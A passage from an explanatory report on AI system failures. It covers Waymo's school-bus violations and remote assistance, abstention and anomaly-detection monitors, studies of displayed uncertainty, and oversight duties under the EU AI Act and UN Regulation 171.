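The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's list *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, shows the case as ongoing, and no later findings appear to be public as of 5 December.

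### How remote assistance works

Waymo described the arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote helpers. Helpers answer requests from the car's software but don't watch the cars. Waymo's system assigns each request to a free helper trained in that type of request, who returns to the pool after answering. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, and it usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

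Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what the helpers can see. The table lists this information alongside what remains private.

| | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The software decides when to ask and whether to use the answer | The rules it follows for either decision |
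| What the helper sees | Live views from the outside cameras, a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and a rewind function | What the helper in Novi looked at, and how well the bus's signals showed up |
| How long an answer takes | "A matter of seconds" on average | How long it took on 12 January |
| How the software weighs the answer | It can reject advice, and Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe paths | How much weight it gives to a yes or a no |
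| How often helpers are needed | Requests per mile have fallen | The number of requests, and any incidents to which a helper's advice contributed |

Markey's office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in. They also gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the helper outdated information, and whether the helper held a US driving licence.

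A slow connection is an unlikely explanation. Waymo puts the typical delay at 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the signals were already on when the car stopped, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene. The licence question mainly concerns Waymo's helpers in the Philippines, who hold local licences and make up about half the total, but this helper was in Michigan.

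Time pressure may be another problem. Waymo says in its letter that it measures helpers on both correctness and handling time, and removes their certification immediately after a mistake. The certification rule encourages care. But helpers, like Bainbridge's plant operators, start without having seen what led up to the scene, and a helper under pressure to be quick may not rewind the video to find out.

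### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

In Austin, a Waymo vehicle correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on because of a remote helper's answer. This was the reverse of the Kenwood High School case, in which people corrected a machine.

The software's question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A helper could reply "No" for at least three reasons:

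- The vehicle doesn't look like a school bus.
- It is a school bus, but its signals are off.
- The helper can't see any active signals.

The first two are reasons to drive on and the third is a reason to wait, but the software received the same word in each case. The NTSB doesn't say whether the helper had a "can't tell" button.

The question also gave the helper little information about the software's evidence. It left out that the car had already stopped for the bus, and whether the software had detected a stop arm. The 3D picture may have supplied some of this, but it could also have misled the helper. If it showed a bus without active signals, a helper who relied on it would have answered with a firm "No" when the software was uncertain.

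The signals may have been hard to read. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so it can be missed in a quick look at a video, though a stop arm stays visible. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has been working with the Austin school district on tests with real buses to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms.

Should the software have accepted the answer? Suppose it had put the chance of active signals at 80%, and helpers get such questions right 98% of the time. Both numbers are invented. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

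(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

So it would be reasonable to think that the signals were probably off, but driving on would still be a bad idea. A one-in-13 chance of passing a bus while children board is far worse than waiting a minute for the bus to leave. Stopped cars can cause problems elsewhere. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions and emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. But one car stopped in front of a school bus, where the law requires it to stop, is a much smaller problem.

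Waymo's safeguard against bad advice probably works less well when a remote helper supplies a fact than when the helper suggests a path. If a helper suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the software can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the software had requested a fact because it couldn't determine it on its own. The path past the bus may well have been free of obstacles, in which case a collision check would not have flagged the illegal manoeuvre.

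### The other cars as misleading evidence

Four other vehicles passed the bus before the helper answered. Drivers who pass a bus without slowing suggest that its signals are off, and this could have influenced the software, the helper or both, though that is a guess. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. The cars in step 2 also drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have blocked the view.

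If the software or the helper did treat the passing cars as evidence, either could easily have given them too much weight. Suppose again that the chance of active signals is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that 20% of drivers pass a bus when its signals are on, and 95% pass when they are off.

| How the three cars in step 2 count | Odds that the signals are on | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 4 : 1 | 80% |
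| As one piece of evidence | 4 × (0.2 / 0.95) = 0.84 : 1 | 46% |
| As three separate pieces | 4 × (0.2 / 0.95)³ = 0.037 : 1 | 4% |

The last row assumes that each driver decided independently. Drivers often copy the car in front, so three drivers doing the same thing may be little better evidence than one.

One passing car isn't strong evidence either, because people often pass school buses illegally. Austin's district reported thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers. A national survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated about 39.3 million violations a year across the United States. A system that learns what is normal from the surrounding traffic could therefore learn to break this law.

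### The recall of December 2025

Waymo's software had been passing stopped school buses for months without a remote helper's mistake causing it. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and said in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had likely happened before.

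Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are supposed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to make room.

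This comes close to contextual misinterpretation. The car had responded to the bus, but the software treated it as a vehicle trying to get past, despite the red lights or stop arm. The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing making way over staying stopped. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

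The violations continued. For most of the later ones, the public record doesn't show whether the software or a helper made the mistake.

| Incident | What happened | Source of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September to November 2025, 12 citations | Cars slowed or stopped for buses, then drove on | Software, according to Waymo |
| 1 December 2025, Austin | A car passed a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute | Not public |
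| 12 January 2026, Austin | A car stopped, sent a question and drove on after a "No" | The helper's answer was wrong, and the software acted on it |
| 14 January 2026, Austin | A car passed a bus on a special-needs route | Not public |
| 19 January 2026, Austin | A car passed a bus as children waited to cross | Not public |
| 25 March 2026, Austin | A car passed a bus while children were boarding | Not public |

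The details of the December case come from Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of a report in The Verge, describes the 19 January case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) describes the March case, which the NTSB has added to its investigation.

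The two failures need different remedies. Better training for helpers can't stop a car that moves off without asking, and a car that does ask can still be told wrongly that the bus's signals are off, however well it predicts what the bus will do.

### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

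The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after that. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Those counts are invented, and the real ones could show a smaller improvement or none. Either way, most of the known incidents came after the fix, so it didn't solve the problem.

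Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations, while the reports in Atlanta have depended on people who happened to be watching.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other faults, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

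### Whether Waymo should have kept driving near school buses

Education Week (2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused Austin's request. It said its updated software did better than human drivers around school buses, and that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. According to the letter to Markey, over 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

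These figures are impressive and a good reason to want such cars on the road, but they are little evidence of how the cars behave around school buses. None of the recorded bus violations caused a collision, so a car could repeatedly pass school buses illegally in Austin without changing the crash statistics, as long as it hit no one.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes the comparison with human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he gives a rough estimate that Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Settling the matter would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus and how often it passes illegally. Comparing Austin's two dozen or so Waymo violations with the thousands by people doesn't help, because people drive far more of the city's cars.

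Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that could force an operator to suspend service. A reader of the post objected that a car that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. That is a fair argument against taking Waymo's cars off the road, but Austin had asked only for a pause at certain hours. Koopman also lists less drastic options, such as adding safety drivers or using online bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses.

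## Models that decline to answer and monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions

Waymo's car in Austin could ask for help because its software registered uncertainty about the bus. Most of the errors described so far came with no sign of doubt. Engineers have two main ways to produce such a sign. The model can abstain, by declining to answer or handing over when its confidence is low, or a separate monitor can check whether the system is facing conditions it can handle. Either signal helps only if it comes at the right moments and leads to a better decision.

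### Answering less often to make fewer mistakes

Researchers judge abstention by two measures, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines for models that handle images and text. In the simplest case they are:

coverage = images answered / all images

selective risk = wrong answers / images answered

The model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the pest-control firm's captioner labels ten night photographs, with these invented results:

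| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 83% | 74% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |

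Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% prevents one more mistake, but the inspector has to open two more photographs.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If the confidence figures are accurate, the model should answer when its confidence is above:

threshold = 1 − (cost of declining / cost of a wrong answer)

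If opening a photograph takes a minute and missing a mouse is as bad as losing 20 minutes, the confidence threshold is 95%. But in the example, a 95% threshold leaves three answers, one of them wrong, so the selective risk rises to 33%. The wrong answer is for a photograph of a live mouse on a desk, which the captioner labelled a computer mouse with 96% confidence.

A developer can avoid relying on the confidence figures by first testing the model on labelled images. The method in *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate is almost certainly below a target. Even if the model makes no mistakes at a threshold fixed in advance, the developer needs 59 checked answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The guarantee covers only images like those in the test, so it no longer holds when the scenes become unusual.

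### How a strong prior gets past the threshold

A confidence threshold for declining to answer helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, and a context prior can prevent that. In the earlier example, the model is 98% confident that every blurred grey shape on a desk is a computer mouse. It is well calibrated, because 98 in every 100 of those shapes are computer mice. But it is just as confident about the two that are live animals, so no threshold can separate them from the rest.

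Calibration then fails when the setting changes. Suppose the firm moves the model to a pet shop where live mice are as common as computer mice. The blurred shape fits a live mouse twice as well, so the odds of a computer mouse are now:

1 : 1 × 1 : 2 = 1 : 2

A model that keeps its office prior still reports 98% confidence. If it is set to decline to answer when its confidence is below 95%, it answers every time, and two-thirds of its answers are wrong.

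Tests on real models show something similar. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small open VLMs 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names, and degraded the photographs in six ways. Ferdous compared each model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the last two columns show how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 50%.

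| Photographs | Accuracy | Stated confidence ranks them correctly | Internal confidence ranks them correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe glare | 87% | 69% | 91% |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 57% | 96% |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 61% | 92% |
| Severe low light | 22% | 68% | 62% |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, including the one where it did no better than guessing. Internal confidence was much more useful until the photographs became very dark, when it fell by only about six points while accuracy fell by 77. The first three rows are each based on about a dozen wrong answers or fewer, so their exact figures are uncertain. The collapse in the dark is much clearer, and it also occurred in the second model. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, which is roughly what Tesla's degradation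 detection does.

A model's internal confidence is not always a better signal than the confidence it reports. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 had to pick the puzzle piece that a person had described. Its internal confidence averaged 97%, but it was right 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it to spread its confidence over all the pieces, it gave its chosen piece a realistic 55% on average. Even so, this figure was higher for right choices than for wrong ones only 65% of the time. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the reported uncertainty, because the model often just switched its confidence to a look-alike.

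Training may help, though it can also improve the confidence figures a model gives without improving what they are based on. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that expectations from language hide a model's uncertainty about the picture, and trains models to state their confidence in what they see separately from their confidence in their reasoning. But in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence VLMs state depends little on the reasoning they have just written, and that calibration training can weaken that link further.

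### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

A separate monitor doesn't need the model to doubt itself. One kind measures the distance between a new scene and scenes that the system has already handled. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, built one for driving that works like this:

1. The developers collect images from drives that the system handled safely.
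2. An image model turns each small patch of these images into a list of 384 numbers. Similar patches get similar lists.
3. On the road, the monitor does the same with each new image.
4. It compares every new patch with the most similar stored one. The less similar they are, the higher the patch's anomaly score.
5. It raises an alarm if a score passes a threshold, which the developers can set by scoring each safe drive against the others.

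A second version groups the patches into objects and scores whole objects. The researchers tested both versions in a driving simulator, along with GPT-4o, which judged whether each image was anomalous. Both distance-based versions ignored very small flagged areas. Each table cell gives the share of unusual images detected, then the share of ordinary images that caused a false alarm.

| Unusual scene | GPT-4o | Patches | Objects |
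| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights carried on a truck | 30%, 6% | 37%, 38% | 54%, 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12%, 3% | 4%, 33% | 17%, 11% |
| Object absent from the stored drives, such as a robot | 62%, 8% | 57%, 33% | 37%, 18% |
| All | 33%, 3% | 36%, 36% | 44%, 17% |

Overall, the patch version flagged ordinary images as often as unusual ones, so an alarm did not indicate that an image was unusual. It did best with new objects and worst with the billboard, where the stop sign and the billboard are both familiar and only the combination is odd. This is a serious weakness because a context prior handles familiar things in the wrong place badly. The object version did better but still missed more than half of the unusual images.

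### Looking for disagreement

Another kind of monitor puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Models trained separately should agree on familiar scenes, where they have all learned the right answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five captioners label a blurred shape "computer mouse" and two label it "live mouse", a person should check the image. But models that share a prior can agree on the wrong answer, as nearly all the tested VLMs did about the five-legged puma.

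For robots, the monitor can compare a model's new plans with its earlier ones. The robot plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive plans are consistent, because a robot that keeps changing where it plans to reach is probably failing. A stalled robot also produces consistent plans, so Sentinel has a VLM judge from video whether the task is progressing.

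Some robot monitors do far better than the driving ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors that read a control model's internal activity. The better of two versions caught 99% of 77 failed attempts and gave false alarms in 3% of 88 successful ones. However, its alarm typically came 10 time steps after the failure began, which may be too late for a failure such as dropping a glass.

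### VLMs as monitors

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a statistical detector can highlight an odd patch of road but can't name it. A VLM can also identify the hazard, which makes it attractive as a monitor for another system.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested a VLM monitor on 235 computer-generated driving clips, most of them five seconds long. In some, the car reacted sensibly to an unusual scene, while in others it made a mistake, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard or driving over a fire hose in use. The VLM first received part of the clip, cut off 2.5 seconds before the end, and chose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compared this choice with what the car did. Hiding the outcome kept the model from treating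 whatever the car did as correct.

This two-step monitor caught 85 of the 110 bad reactions and gave false alarms on 15 of the 125 good ones. The same VLM, judging each video in one step, caught 59 and gave 9 false alarms. A variant of the two-step monitor with nearly the same overall score caught 65 of the 70 needless reactions but only 19 of the 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

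The variant was also slow, taking 46.9 seconds on a typical clip. A car at 44 mph, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, would travel more than 900 metres in that time. Such a monitor could be useful for reviewing recorded drives, but it is too slow to stop a car. The researchers also chose the model using clips from the same collection, so the results may somewhat overstate its performance.

VLMs can also check whether a car is still within its operational design domain (ODD). Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, asked four VLMs to identify 232 conditions, such as types of weather, signs and road markings, in 2,320 photographs. The best found 73%. The researchers consider this too low for use in a moving car, but good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight.

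Assumed context can also mislead a monitor. GPT-4o found 40% of the conditions when the prompt gave it a plain list to choose from, but 22% when it first had to classify the type of road and then choose only conditions that suited that type. If it misclassified the road, it could not choose correct conditions that didn't suit the type it had picked.

### Marking the doubtful words

A caption may contain one false word among fifty true ones, so withholding the whole caption discards a lot of accurate information. In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) trained a small model to estimate the probability that each word of a VLM's output is part of a hallucination.

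The training data consists of correct texts about images into which GPT-4 inserted false details. Many of these details were chosen to imitate typical VLM errors, such as adding something that usually appears with an object or giving one object the colour of another. The 155,953 samples mark exactly which words are false and whether the error concerns an object, an attribute, a relation or the scene.

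The marker did very well on one-word answers and single sentences, but less well on captions, which averaged 58 words, about three of them false. The table scales the marker's results to ten average captions, which total 575 words, 27 of them false. The second row uses the probabilities that LLaVA, a VLM, gave to the words.

| Method | False words marked | False words missed | True words marked |
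| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained marker | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| Word probabilities | 8 | 19 | 60 |

If a reader checked the 27 words that the trained marker flags, about 70% of the checks would be worthwhile, compared with just over 10% for words flagged using word probabilities.

The test may be easier than real use. GPT-4 inserted the false details into finished texts, so the marker could have learned to recognise insertions as well as mismatches with the picture. When the researchers added heavy noise to objects in the images, the marker's average estimated probability of a hallucination rose only from 19.7% to 20.8%. That estimate should rise much more if the marker tracks the visual evidence, because the noise makes the objects hard to see.

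### Learning where a system fails

People can compensate for an imperfect system if they learn when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting paid off only if Marvin's chance of being right, p, was above 80%:

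4p = 16(1 − p), so p = 0.8

The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by working out when to distrust Marvin. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

When Marvin failed on a simple class of objects, such as small circles, most workers eventually learned to override it. One worker first thought the problem was small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about half the game to find the real rule. Workers scored lower when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, and generally also when the objects had more visible features.

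Random errors were the hardest for workers to learn. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in its weak area and 15% of the others, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed near half. So a system with slightly more errors, all of the same obvious kind, may be safer to work with than a more accurate one whose errors seem random.

Learning was easier in the game than in most real settings. Workers saw the result after every choice, while someone who relies on captions may never discover a mistake. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Finally, workers could see whether an object was a small circle, whereas an inspector who knows that a captioner fails on live mice can't apply that knowledge if they see only the caption, because it describes a computer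 mouse.

### Whether displayed uncertainty improves decisions

If people can't tell when a system is likely to fail, perhaps the system can warn them. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and decided whether to accept the AI's choice of piece. The AI was right only 36% of the time. The last column is calculated from this accuracy rate and the two acceptance rates.

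| What people got | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Right decisions overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The description, with doubt expressed only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The description, with doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
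| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Attaching doubt only to the AI's wrong choices helped people about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers had used the answer key to identify those choices, which nobody can do in practice. When the doubt was based on the AI's own reported uncertainty, it appeared on 13 right choices as well as 29 wrong ones, and people became warier of both. They accepted those 13 right choices 49% of the time, compared with 87% when no doubt was attached.

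The researchers conclude that poorly targeted expressions of doubt can do more harm than good. Their data support only the weaker claim that these added no clear benefit to the description, because the differences between those two groups weren't statistically significant. The finding about the plain description may be more practical, since a person who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can spot the error without a confidence score.

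Marking the uncertainty of individual words could also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions without images, helped by a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty scores, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the argument, or for each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link to check | Answered correctly |
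| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unmarked words seemed to have been checked. Scores for each step led people to check less themselves. The model was often overconfident, so more accurate scores might have worked better.

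Displayed uncertainty can also lower people's confidence without changing how well they decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a test of a forecasting tool for planning nurses' shifts. Professionals felt less sure of their decisions when the tool displayed its uncertainty, but their confidence wasn't significantly related to their performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but didn't by themselves improve joint decisions. Poelitz and colleagues, who cite the same experiment, attribute this to people struggling with the same cases as the model. A warning is most useful to someone who has another source of evidence, such as a sharper photograph or a view of the road.

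### Missed warnings and ignored warnings

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more failures and produces more false alarms. Suppose, for example, that each of the two driving monitors Adejumo and colleagues tested watches 10,000 five-second clips, about 14 hours of driving, and the car reacts badly in ten of them.

| Monitor | Bad reactions caught | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
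| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 5.4 | 719 | 70 seconds |
| Two steps | 7.7 | 1,199 | 42 seconds |

False-alarm rates in real use should be lower than in the test, where even the good reactions took place in deliberately confusing scenes. But a monitor that judges a clip every five seconds can wrongly flag at most one ordinary clip in 720, or 0.14%, if it is to give only one false alarm an hour, and the two-step monitor's false-alarm rate in the test was 12%.

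Drivers won't respond to every alarm if nearly all of them are false. If they act on 90% of the one-step monitor's alarms but only half of the two-step monitor's, they will deal with 4.8 of the ten bad reactions with the one-step monitor and 3.9 with the two-step monitor. The two-step monitor is then less safe, although it detects more bad reactions.

When a car acts on alarms by itself, nobody can ignore them, but false alarms become more dangerous. Ünal and colleagues note that a monitor that wrongly reports an exit from the ODD can make a car stop or hand over control in dense traffic. They preferred GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their easier second test, GPT-4o found 92% of the road features and Gemini found 98%, but 18% of GPT-4o's detections were false, compared with 29% of Gemini's.

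Detection rates are therefore a poor measure of a monitor's value until someone specifies what happens after the alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes testing a robot's monitor together with the response to its alarm. The researchers return the robot to the state it was in at the alarm, try an intervention, and measure whether the robot can still finish its task and what downsides the intervention has. An alarm that correctly predicts a failure scores badly if it comes too late to prevent it, or if intervening is worse than letting the robot carry on.

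## What operators are told about limits and what they understand

Monitors miss many unfamiliar scenes, so operators still need to know beforehand where a system is likely to fail. European law requires the makers of some AI systems to give them this information, but the evidence on drivers gives little reason to expect that operators will read, remember and act on it.

### Instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

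The AI Act puts its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 13 requires the provider to supply clear instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- how accurate it was in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy
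- circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- how people should oversee it

If the Act covered the pest-control firm's captioner, for example, the second item would require the provider to mention a known weakness with night photographs.

Under Article 14, the provider must make it possible for the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware of" automation bias.

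Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing the bias between providers and deployers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle requirements such as proper understanding of a system's limits.

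Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply? |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some in education, employment and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
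| High-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars | Not directly |

Section B products are an exception, governed instead by the law on each type of product, according to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

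Many systems already in use will be exempt for longer. The duties apply to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

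The EU AI Act might not have helped at Kenwood High School. A European school's gun detector could fall outside the Act's high-risk category, because Annex III doesn't list weapon detection, though it lists AI that dispatches emergency services. Even if the Act applied, Article 14 is about the people assigned to oversee the system. At Kenwood those people did their job, and the principal, who wasn't one of them, made the mistake.

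The Act does even less for a blind person using a captioning app at home. General-purpose captioning isn't on the high-risk list, and a private user isn't a deployer, so Article 13 gives that user no right to instructions.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers car systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and Tesla's FSD is an example. In countries that apply the regulation, including EU members, a carmaker must convince an approval authority that the system complies before selling cars with it.

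The regulation uses the term "system boundaries" for the limits within which the maker designed the system to help, and for the conditions that affect whether it works as intended. These boundaries serve much the same purpose as an ODD.

| Stage | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| Before approval | The maker describes the boundaries, identifies those the system can detect, and justifies why failing to detect the others is safe |
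| Switching on | The system must not start assisting if it has detected that it is outside a boundary |
| Approaching a boundary | If the system identifies the boundary, it informs the driver "with appropriate lead time" |
| Past a boundary | If the system identifies this, it notifies the driver immediately and stops assisting in a controllable way |
| Informing customers | The maker explains capabilities, limits and boundaries free of charge, in language a non-technical reader can understand |
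| Describing the system | The maker must not mislead customers about capabilities, limits or level of automation |

The duties to warn depend on the system detecting the boundary, and the regulation requires only that it "shall aim to" detect it. NHTSA reported that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras. A system with that fault could drive into fog without triggering any duty to warn, because it wouldn't have detected the fog. The maker's best incentive to prevent this comes earlier, when it must justify every declared boundary the system can't detect.

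Makers must also monitor the driver. Above 10 km/h, the car has to tell a driver who looks away to look back at the road within five seconds at most. If the driver ignores this, the warning must intensify within three more seconds, and the car must begin its emergency stop procedure no later than ten seconds after that. A car at 30 metres per second could therefore travel 540 metres between the driver looking away and the start of the procedure:

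(5 + 3 + 10) × 30 = 540 metres

If Uber's car in Tempe had waited the full five seconds before warning Vasquez, the first warning during her last glance down would have come about a second before impact. The regulation also requires makers to address repeated short glances, and a system that did so might have caught her inattention sooner.

The regulation's introduction acknowledges that neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the manufacturer's materials. It also warns that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to supervise it less.

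Even so, the rules are becoming more permissive. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a new series of amendments. These let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group that opposes the change. ETSC argues that a camera can check where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is paying attention. *UN Regulation No 171* acknowledges this limit.

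Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after regulatory pressure, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026). EU member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### After-the-fact regulation in the United States

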